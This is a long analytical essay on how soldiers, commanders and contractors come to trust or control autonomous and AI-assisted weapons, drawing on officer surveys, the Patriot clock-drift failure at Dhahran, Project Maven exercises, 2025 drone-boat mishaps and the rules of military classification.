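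Danks uses "values" in a more modest sense that doesn't require a system to have a conscience. He told Increment that to judge whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation, people need to know what it prioritises, how it values the world and which actions are available to it. Suppose the designers program the drone to turn back whenever it cannot distinguish a launcher from a lorry. A crew that knows this mechanical rule has reason to expect the drone to turn back from an ambiguous vehicle that nobody foresaw.

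Thick trust therefore seems to combine an understanding of someone's priorities with a belief that they care what happens to you and will answer for what they do. A soldier can understand a machine's priorities, but the machine cannot care about the soldier or answer for its actions. Understanding its priorities may be enough, provided that a human accepts responsibility for the weapon. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, likewise describes trust in AI as a set of expectations about its behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. It adds that trust also depends on military organisation, leadership and the purpose of the system.

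Even the modest version is difficult in practice, because the drone turns back only if its software registers that the vehicle is ambiguous, and the software could instead classify a lorry as a launcher with high confidence. If the designers trained the software on examples, they may not know what it learned, even though they know what they rewarded. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force fellow's paper with the same title as Roff and Danks's article, grades language models on character as well as competence and control. A good grade for character can help predict how a model will behave, but it is not evidence that the model has a conscience.

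### Whether operating limits restore predictability

The fifth premise may require more predictability than soldiers need. A commander doesn't need to know the drone's route if engineers can guarantee that it will stay in the valley, attack once and return within 40 minutes. All equipment has operating limits. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that jams less often in a temperate forest than in a sandy desert. Soldiers who know this can still trust the rifle, and perhaps they could trust a planning weapon if they knew its limits.

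Limits on place and time are much easier to enforce than limits on the type of target, because they need little more than a map, a clock and a way to track position. A rule such as "attack only launchers" depends on the same sensors and software whose mistakes it is meant to contain. Danks told Increment that AI developers are very good at making systems reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at making systems that recognise which context they are in. Enemies will also try to create misleading contexts, just as pranksters can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign by putting tape on it.

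For this reason Danks wants a person to examine the weapon and its surroundings before each mission and decide whether to launch it. He is wary of an off switch that works during the mission, because the enemy would try to use it. But circumstances can change after launch. A loitering munition, which circles while it searches for a target, may still be flying when refugees enter an area that was empty when the person checked.

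Tight limits are therefore more useful for an air defence site than for a drone on a long search. Roff and Danks could reply that a weapon confined tightly enough to be predictable is no longer autonomous in their sense. Their objection would rest partly on how they define autonomy, but in practice each limit that makes the drone easier to predict also removes some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

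### Trust or control

Many lawyers and diplomats ask for control instead of trust. McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, observes that the idea of relying on trust is almost absent from international discussions about regulating autonomous weapons, although developers of military AI often make trust their goal. Existing law barely addresses what the relationship between people and their weapons should be.

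An advantage of control is that nobody has to decide whether a machine has values. An inspector can check that a weapon has a boundary, a time limit and a way to deactivate it, but cannot easily check what its crew believe. The case for trust is that control is never complete. A commander who sets a boundary still depends on the weapon to stay within it, and may be unable to intervene once a drone is out of radio range. McFarland points out that speaking of trust at least acknowledges this uncertainty.

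McFarland takes two views of trust and control from research on how organisations are run. In the first, they are substitutes, so people who trust less need more formal control. After White's death, the US Air Force replaced trust with control by withdrawing the Patriot units' permission to fire on their own judgement. In the second view, trust and control are complements that can strengthen each other. For instance, a crew may be more willing to use automatic mode if they know they can abort a missile in flight.

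McFarland suggests a compromise in which the law limits what a weapon may do without interfering unduly in how it stays within those limits. Designers would then make sure that operators never have to trust the weapon beyond those limits. This makes control the main aim and gives trust a smaller role. The division is sensible for limits on place and time, but less so for rules about targets, which engineers cannot reliably enforce. McFarland also cautions that there is very little research on reconciling trust and control in military AI, and that the organisational studies concern relationships between people.

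### Who benefits from talk of trust

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines American, British and Australian military documents and argues that the language of trust helps get military robots and AI adopted, while diverting attention from whom armed forces will use them against and why. In the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, trust is valuable because it "enables rapid adoption and operationalization of new technology". Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote that its immediate challenge was to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" responsible development.

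Industry uses similar language. *Trust in AI*, by the British defence contractor QinetiQ, refers to the "acceptance challenge" of military AI and says it is no longer adequate to insist on meaningful human control. If the goal is acceptance, a crew's distrust of a weapon looks like an obstacle even when it is justified.

The armed forces can reasonably reply that in many of their documents they ask for appropriate or justified trust, which amounts to calibrated trust, and that too little trust can be as dangerous as too much. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, the philosopher Adam Henschke distinguishes people's trust in a system from whether the system deserves it. One way to tell which of these the people running a weapons programme care about is to see how they react when testers find a fault and crews begin to rely on the weapon less. If they want calibrated trust, they should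 count this as a success.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found that officers can be willing to use a technology they do not trust, although military documents often assume that trust must come first. Lushenko, an Army officer, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The armed services will draw future generals and admirals from these officers, but they were a convenience sample and do not represent the services as a whole.

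Each officer read one of five scenarios and rated trust and support from 1 to 5. Four scenarios varied whether AI served battlefield or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines oversaw it. The fifth, a baseline, did not vary these features. Trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower than the baseline under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight.

The officers gave the most support to battlefield AI under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls minotaur warfare, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences, and said in the podcast that military culture has taught them to support technologies they distrust.

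Another, more innocent explanation is that officers reasonably favour a weapon before they trust it because they expect engineers to improve it or an enemy to have one soon. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, and the article does not give the number of officers in each group. Still, the finding weakens Danks's argument that armed forces have a strong reason not to use weapons they distrust, namely that whoever deploys one will be blamed if it fails. Officers may worry less about blame when they approve a technology for someone else to deploy.

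*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment from the same month and colleges. Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of it, with nine features varied at random. *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute), Lushenko's earlier account of what appears to be the same survey, reports more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers. The table shows average trust from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

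| Feature in the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Mixed autonomy, with some human control | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Highest risk to civilians | 0.47 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Full autonomy reduced trust, as Roff and Danks would expect, and reduced it further when the technology carried out strikes. But officers also trusted manually operated AI less than the mixed kind, so trust did not fall steadily as autonomy rose. Average trust in fully autonomous AI was 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale, which is slightly above neutral. Whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference to trust, nor did whether an adversary had also adopted it.

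The low score for civilian risk raises doubt about whether the survey measured only trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and likens this to Roff and Danks's trust based on prediction. But the scenarios told officers how many civilians the technology would kill, so they didn't have to predict it. Officers who gave low scores were probably judging whether the deaths were acceptable, so their scores partly reflected moral approval, which is a problem for anyone designing a trust questionnaire.

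In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 future officers, all cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccuracy, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission. Sparrow warned in the podcast against simply deferring to younger people on such questions, because people who grow up with a technology may not be critical enough of it.

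*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied behaviour as well as attitudes. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

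In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The cadets still did better after the researchers allowed for skill at the task and knowledge of AI. However, the surveys were three years apart, and the researchers cannot prove that military training made the difference.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of these trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because they count anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The analysis includes 516 of the roughly 524 easy trials with AI advice that the design would produce for the cadets, so it seems to include many in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer.

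The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they had read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", compared with 4.6 per cent when they had read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or machine made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so it was no more accurate when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

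Applying these findings to weapons in service requires caution. The officers judged imaginary technologies, and the cadets could ignore the advice they received, which is easier than stopping a gun that is about to fire. Officers in other countries may think similarly. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations.

### Trusting the people who vouch for the weapon

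The cadets knew only what the researchers told them about the imaginary adviser's testing. Real crews also rely mostly on what other people tell them about a weapon, so they may need thick trust mainly in the people who vouch for it. A tester has reasons and values in the ordinary sense, and a soldier can ask what the tester tried, who pays for the work and what would have counted as a failure. Building trust between people is a separate problem, but armed forces have much more experience with it than with trusting machines.

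An endorsement is informative only if the person would have withheld it from a bad weapon. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a weapon is reliable at their new base. An independent tester would endorse 95 per cent of reliable weapons and 20 per cent of unreliable ones. If the tester endorses this one, the chance that it is reliable becomes

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92.

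An endorsement from a salesperson who would endorse 98 per cent of reliable weapons and 80 per cent of unreliable ones raises the figure only to about 74 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a crew should ask when the person endorsing a weapon last advised against using one. Pfaff and colleagues note that most AI expertise is in industry and academia, so the people best able to vouch for a weapon may work for the company that sells it.

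Trust in people does not fully solve Roff and Danks's problem, because a planning weapon that can surprise its crew can also surprise its testers, however honest they are. The testers can vouch for the boundary around the valley, and perhaps for the drone's tendency to turn back when a vehicle is ambiguous, but not for how it will behave in a situation unlike any they have tried. A crew has good reason to trust a tester who admits this.

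## Building trust between soldiers, contractors and commanders

A crew that takes someone's word about a weapon will suffer if that person is wrong. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable in this way. It separates trust from trustworthiness, which depends on a person's ability (competence in a particular field), benevolence (how far they seem to want to do you good) and integrity (whether they keep to principles you find acceptable). Some people also trust more readily than others, so two sergeants may disagree about whether to trust the same technician.

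Suppose a contractor's technician tells the crew of the air-base gun that an update has fixed the false tracks over the motorway. The technician may know the radar very well but know little about the recognition software, which came from another company. The technician lives on the base and would share the danger if the gun failed, which is some evidence of goodwill. Integrity is harder to judge, because the crew would need to know whether the technician would report a fault that might lose the company its next order.

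A commander who asks the crew whether the gun is ready may get an unreliable answer. Soldiers who run the console well may be poor judges of whether the gun suits a new site, and a week before certification they may be reluctant to admit that automatic mode still confuses them. If they are only repeating the technician's assurance that the update works, the commander is relying on the technician too, perhaps unknowingly. The commander can find out by asking the crew how they know. An answer based on their own observation, such as "We watched the motorway for three hot afternoons", is better than "the company told us".

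Strength in one quality may not make up for weakness in another. Wiglaf Journal's *Trust and Business Relationships* suggests that people hand over responsibility only when their trust on all three counts outweighs the risk. It also cites Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone's finding that trust in a person is distinct from trust between organisations. A crew may therefore trust the technician but not the company, and have to build trust again when a new technician arrives.

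Procedures can build trust, as personal qualities can. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, studied employees' trust in top management for 14 months. Trust rose when the employer introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and employees' judgements of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link between the system and trust. A fault-reporting system that reliably produces answers might similarly build a weapon crew's trust in a contractor. The comparison is loose because managers control their employees' careers, whereas contractors have no such control over a crew.

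### Trust between people who have just met

Armed forces often bring strangers together days before an operation. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) describes teams whose members have to decide quickly whether to trust each other, using whatever information they have. According to the reference article *Swift trust theory*, members assume trust at first, then verify and adjust it.

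*Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* argues that trust formed before people interact and trust formed through interaction develop by fundamentally different processes. Knowing someone's rank or company may give a team enough trust to work together on the first day, but it doesn't build more trust over time. For a crew to trust a technician more, they have to see the technician at work.

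A crew that accepts a technician's account of a gun without testing it may not discover a mistake until the gun is in automatic mode during an attack. The crew could instead ask the technician, on the first day, to make the gun fail in a simulator and to predict what the screen will show. A correct prediction is evidence of ability, and willingness to demonstrate a failure is some evidence of integrity.

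### How sales, blame and short postings damage trust

A company that sells a weapon has a reason to describe it favourably. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* found a gap between Anduril's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones. Anduril had called its Altius drone battle-ready, but in November 2025 one fell 8,000 feet into the ground during an Air Force test and another spiralled down soon afterwards. The company called these isolated examples among hundreds of tests. Reuters could not establish how many test flights had failed, so the crashes do not show how reliable the drone is. Crews also cannot learn the drone's operating limits from the term "battle-ready".

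Anduril published an account of its test problems after Reuters asked for comment. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as admitting that "we do fail … a lot" and arguing that failures are an essential part of thousands of tests a year. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but crews need the list of failures before a reporter asks for it.

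Suspicion of companies can also go too far. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed people who developed the Maven Smart System, a military targeting aid. Some contractors felt that government staff saw them as "dirty contractors" who cared only about money, although several companies had worked at a loss or started before a contract was final. A company that works at a loss to impress an important customer may still want the next contract, so its record of disclosing faults without being asked is a better guide to whether it can be trusted than its motives are.

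People who expect to be blamed have a reason to hide what they do not understand, so an operator may not admit that a screen is confusing. After the *John S. McCain* collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but according to *Machine Failing*, nobody held the organisations behind its navigation software accountable. Ding argues that boards of inquiry, typically staffed by military operators, avoid examining the design process because they do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* shootdown never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system.

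Short postings remove people just as others have learned how far to trust them. Suppose a technician, a crew chief and a commander each serve two years, with unrelated starting dates. On a day picked at random, each has between 0 and 24 months left, and on average the first of them leaves after

24 / (3 + 1) = 6 months.

Probasco recommends exempting especially effective leaders from normal personnel rules so that they can stay with a project. This preserves the relationships but makes the project more dependent on a few individuals. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how rotation affects trust in a weapon crew.

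### When developers hear from users too late

Some of the damage happens before the crew meets the company. Ding traces military software accidents to the "waterfall" method of development, which moves in sequence from requirements to design, coding, testing and use. Crews usually try the system near the end, when the basic design is difficult and expensive to change. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

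Consulting crews late can cause accidents in three ways: screens and controls end up confusing, hazards that arise only from the way crews really work go unnoticed, and known faults remain because they have become too expensive to fix. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

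Patriot's difficulty telling friends from enemies is the best evidence for the theory. The problem had come up in training exercises before the 2003 shootdowns. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Ding's explanation is the way Raytheon, the main contractor, had modernised the software since 1985. The developers concentrated on technical requirements and left crews to handle the software's identification errors. Nobody tested whether crews could do this until it was too late to change the basic design.

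The failure at Dhahran in 1991 fits less neatly. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour contains 36,000 ticks:

36,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034 seconds.

That seems trivial, but a Scud missile covers more than a kilometre and a half every second. The radar looked for the missile inside a predicted area called a range gate, and the longer the computer ran, the further this area moved from the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, gives these figures:

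| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Approximate shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, Patriot could not track an incoming missile because the missile would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

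Patriot's designers had expected it to spend only a few hours at each site. American commanders had portable devices that could record its performance, but did not use them for fear that they would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot project office received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. But it assumed that other crews did not run the system for so long, and never calculated when the error would become disabling. Tracking failed at a shift of 50 per cent, so simple proportion would have given the answer:

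8 × (50 / 20) = 20 hours.

On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. The Scud struck on 25 February, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Restarting the computer every few hours would have prevented the error from building up, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds.

Ding holds that specialists gave the software correction low priority, while Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging transport in wartime. Both accounts include the same mistaken assumption about how crews used the system. The project office could correct the software and, as far as anyone knows, wanted to protect the troops. Even if the crews had trusted the office completely, they might still not have known when to restart the system.

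### A counter-case and two rival explanations

Ding's counterexample is Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software factory, which develops programs in short cycles with frequent user feedback. Its planning tool scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US military moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days. There were more flights than the tool could handle, and it began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the team had made several repairs after testing them in a separate copy of the system, while liaison officers relayed what users needed. The project that Kessel Run replaced had begun in 2006 and still had little contact with users a decade later.

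Kessel Run's success is limited evidence about weapons. It concerns one operation, in which a mistake was unlikely to do worse than leave an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which might have forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. A fault introduced by a 12-hour repair to an autonomous gun could kill someone. The retesting that the Pentagon's directive requires would also slow such a repair.

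Two older theories explain accidents differently. Normal-accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems that are also tightly coupled, meaning that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand the details, while tightly coupled systems need central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Supporters of high-reliability theory are more optimistic. They point to the excellent safety records of the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, which they attribute to habits such as deferring to expertise and learning from failure.

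Ding mainly objects that both theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. He argues that Dhahran was not a normal accident, because engineers understood the fault and had a correction, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. GAO's report makes that last claim doubtful. Israeli units found the fault because they recorded how their Patriots performed. American commanders who were equally keen to learn could have done the same, or asked what "very long" meant. Consulting crews earlier might not have helped, because the Army originally designed Patriot for a mobile war against Soviet aircraft in Europe, and crews would have described how they would use it in that war.

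Each theory explains only part of the other accidents. The false missile tracks that may have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown were hard to foresee, as normal-accident theory would predict, but the identification faults were well known. Patriot crews were inexperienced, as high-reliability theory would predict, but even experts would have had little time to overrule the computer. High-reliability theory also favours letting experienced operators depart from procedure, which went badly on the *McCain*. Its captain found the automated functions hard to understand and got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed safeguards.

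Ding's cases show how late consultation can lead to an accident, but not how much it adds to the risk. He selected three accidents and one success, all American. Most military software came from the waterfall method, so many systems without a notorious accident did too. There is still a strong case for consulting users early, because it costs little compared with redesigning a finished weapon. The Dhahran accident suggests that developers also have to keep listening to users after the weapon enters service.

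### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has tried since 2020 to keep users and developers working together. It worked with at least 21 companies to adapt the Maven Smart System, which collects images and sensor data, marks possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Maven is a targeting aid, not an autonomous weapon. People choose the targets and approve the strikes before a separate unit fires, so they have a chance to reject a wrong suggestion.

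The corps developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, the exercises began as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement and now take place three times a year. Probasco's team attended one in June 2023. Participants find possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out those they cannot lawfully attack, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. They start with basic simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

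The exercises followed a 90-day cycle. Companies developed a feature, soldiers tried it and the results determined the next goals, so soldiers could test a company's claims within about three months. Sometimes several companies competed on the same task. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed the suppliers, could add or drop them quickly. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Some also went with the corps on deployments abroad.

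Many soldiers at first doubted that AI would be useful to the artillery, but they later learned to calibrate their trust in it to the conditions. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it, and they sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. The 18th Airborne Corps also checks accuracy every 90 days by having people stand over the analysts as they confirm or reject the system's identifications, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

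Probasco attributes much of the success to "trilingual" leaders, who understood military operations, technology and government contracting. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who had overseen procurement staff, devised a contracting strategy that allowed rapid experiments and let the project move from intelligence analysis to artillery when that looked more useful. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an Army artilleryman, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. He constantly introduced companies to soldiers with problems to solve and taught both sides how to work together. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged the two men on how efficiently the corps dealt with targets, not on software milestones. A leader who didn't understand contracting might have known what the soldiers needed but not how to change the contract to get it.

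The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated American cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Probasco gives no measurements to support this comparison, and two decades of progress in sensors and networks probably explain some of the difference. The comparison is about efficiency and does not show how often the smaller cell chose the wrong target. In 2024 the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C" and said he would welcome anything better.

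Army leaders hoped that units could eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which leaves little time to question the system's suggestions.

This kind of trust may be hard to extend as Maven's use grows. The Wire China reported in 2026 that all US military commands now use the system. Most of those users probably cannot work beside an engineer the way the soldiers in North Carolina did. Even the corps found its arrangements hard to keep. It closed a data company it had set up in 2022, which Cogbill attributed to guidance against provisional units.

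### The drone-boat mishaps of 2025

The US Navy had less success when it brought several companies together to test autonomous boats. The boats were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that was supposed to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025. BlackSea built many of the boats, and Anduril and L3Harris supplied competing software to steer them. The tests show how organisations fail to coordinate, but not how crews supervise an armed machine, because none of the boats carried live ammunition.

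In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's software. More than a dozen failed to follow instructions and idled in the water, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, and crews spent the night towing them in. Four sailors complained of safety violations in a follow-up report and wrote that company representatives had misguided the military, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. They warned of "extreme risk to force" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration.

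The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that it had fixed the fault and that such exercises are meant to expose problems between systems built on different assumptions. Anduril's reply addresses the complaint about ability, since a test is the right place for software to fail. But fixing the software does not resolve the sailors' complaint about misguidance, which concerns integrity.

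In June a boat with L3Harris software capsized the vessel that was towing it. Katrina Manson describes the accident in the book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were …* (2026) excerpts. The crews were supposed to leave autonomy mode off until the boats were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that released the safety lock, and the boat switched into autonomy mode. Its software was programmed to keep it 80 metres from every other object, but the tow line was shorter than that. The boat sped up, slowed down and swerved across the towing vessel's path until the vessel overturned and threw its captain into the water. Another crew rescued him, and he was not seriously injured.

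Keeping 80 metres away is a sensible rule for open water, and towing a boat out of harbour is ordinary seamanship, but the combination was dangerous. The towing captain also had no way to take control, although he was most at risk.

L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake did not work for the company. Even if that is true, it does not explain why one mistaken message could start a boat under tow. To fix the design, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons.

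In July a Saronic boat and a BlackSea boat collided off California while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Reuters, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge, reported that software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software, had contributed to both the collision and a capsizing. The Navy and the boatbuilders declined to comment. When one company makes the boat and another the software, each may understand its own product, but someone has to be responsible for how the two work together.

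The technology has since been useful in operations. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reported that a Saronic boat sent to the region in March picked up the crew. The rescue is an encouraging sign for the boat, but it does not show whether sailors and suppliers now trust each other more.

### Developers near the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives companies faster and harsher feedback than any exercise. Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones there early in the war, but they performed poorly against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers who used them. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flights. Anduril responded that everyone had trouble with jamming at the time.

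Anduril says it then kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously at its own expense. They watched the drones in use, installed updates and collected data for a redesigned model, the Ghost X, which arrived in December 2023. The company maintains this model solved the earlier problems. A Ghost X later spun out of control during an American exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor fault that it has since corrected.

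This is plausible evidence that engineers learn faster when they work beside the people who use their product, but most of it comes from the company or from unnamed critics. Ukraine's armed forces decline to discuss how Anduril's equipment performs because the law restricts such information. The case also covers only one American manufacturer's reconnaissance drones. According to a Ukrainian minister, 96 per cent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. Makers close to their users may have an advantage, but price and supply could explain the figure equally well.

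### Choosing how soldiers and companies should communicate

Embedding engineers with units is probably the fastest way to solve problems that users can show but not easily describe. It also gives engineers and users time together, which turns quick, provisional trust into trust based on experience. But embedded engineers are expensive, and there will never be enough of them for every unit. Their loyalty is also divided, so an engineer may hesitate to tell a crew that a rival's product would be safer. Each engineer also tends to know only one company's part of the machine, so a boat with parts from two suppliers needs engineers from both, or someone who understands how the parts connect.

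Soldiers in design teams can influence a weapon before its basic design is fixed, when Ding thinks their influence matters most. But they also need authority within the team. During the development of Aegis, an engineer who had used earlier shipboard systems in Vietnam argued strenuously that the display should show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but it was built without that feature. Soldiers' experience also goes out of date, so a design team needs new soldiers every year or two.

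Soldiers may choose the product themselves instead of joining the designers. In July 2025 Hegseth gave troops more authority to test and buy small drones directly, as Defense News' *Jammed and confused* reported. This leaves fewer intermediaries between users and makers, but it may bypass the independent testers who could check a salesperson's claims.

Liaison posts, such as those of the Kessel Run officers who relayed users' needs in 2021, cost less than putting engineers in every unit. A post can outlast its holder if the next one inherits a record of open faults and promises. The risk is that everything passes through one person, who may soften bad news or not understand it. A liaison officer for an autonomous weapon should therefore have direct access to the designers and some of the trilingual leaders' knowledge of contracts.

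In the United States, the government's contract rights to a weapon's technical data depend largely on who paid for the development, not on personal relationships. The government can generally use and share the data freely if it paid for everything, but if the company paid, the government usually needs its permission to show the details to a competitor. Commercial software normally comes with the company's own licence. When suppliers improve a system at their own expense, as some did for Maven, the armed forces may therefore have weaker rights to explain or repair it.

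Owning the rights to data is also of little use unless the contract requires the company to deliver it. Failure reports may be the most valuable item for shared understanding. Each should state what happened, the software version, the conditions, and the limit crews should observe until the fault is fixed. At Dhahran that limit was 20 hours. Companies will worry that rivals could use such reports to win sales. To address this, a contract can restrict the reports to safety purposes while still requiring the company to send them to every unit that uses the weapon and every supplier whose product connects to it.

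Reports can reach a commander even when a conversation fails. Suppose an engineer tells the crew about 80 per cent of faults, and the crew passes on 80 per cent of what it hears. The commander then learns about

0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of them.

If a separate failure report reaches the commander half the time, independently of the conversation, the figure rises to

1 − (0.36 × 0.5) = 82 per cent.

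The numbers are invented. Much of the gain would disappear if the same engineer wrote the report, because anything the engineer left out would probably be missing from both.

The best combination of measures depends on the buyer and the weapon. A new weapon whose software changes monthly needs soldiers in the design team and engineers beside its first crews. Crews of an older air defence system can rely more on liaison officers and failure reports, because its design changes less and its faults are better known. A foreign buyer has less choice. Taiwan's army, which received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, is an ocean away from their designers. The best time for such a buyer to ask for failure reports is before it signs the contract, while the company still wants the sale.

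## Sharing knowledge across classification levels and compartments

A contract can require a company to report every failure of a weapon. But if a report explains how an enemy could cause the failure, the government will probably classify it, and many of the people who need it will never read it. This secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knows what conditions make a weapon fail can create them. For example, if the other side learned that a certain jammer blinds the air-base gun, it would bring that jammer to every attack.

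Secrecy matters even more for autonomous weapons than for human gunners, because every gun with the same software will make the same mistake until engineers correct it, whereas a trick that fools one gunner may not fool the next. An enemy can also exploit sensible safety rules. If it knew that a drone turns back whenever it cannot tell a launcher from a lorry, it could cover its launchers with canvas.

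Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 per cent for 20 testers, and

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent for 500 crew members and pilots.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why officials prefer small groups. But the calculation leaves out the harm that secrecy causes. Crews who have never heard of the jammer will leave the gun in automatic mode when it is blind.

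### How the rules decide who may know

American classification levels depend on the harm a leak could do. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, reserves Confidential for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. For Secret the expected damage is "serious", and for Top Secret it is "exceptionally grave". Only designated officials can classify new information. They normally record their decisions in a classification guide, which lists facts about a programme and the level of each.

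Everyone else follows the guide or copies the markings on the source. An engineer who takes a fact from a Top Secret report therefore has to mark the new document Top Secret, unless the guide or the source puts that fact at a lower level. A harmless instruction such as "restart every eight hours" can then end up in a document that the crew is not cleared to read. The officials who write the guide can guard against this with little effort when a programme begins, by classifying operating limits at the level of the crews who need them, even if the reasons for those limits are classified higher.

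A reader of classified material must have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. The person who judges the need to know may know little about a gun crew's daily work.

Special access programmes, which create compartments around particularly sensitive projects, are stricter still. In the Pentagon, normally only the defence secretary or the deputy can set one up. Under the order, they can do so when the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough, and the number of people admitted should be "reasonably small". The Pentagon does not acknowledge some of these programmes, so a crew cannot ask to join them.

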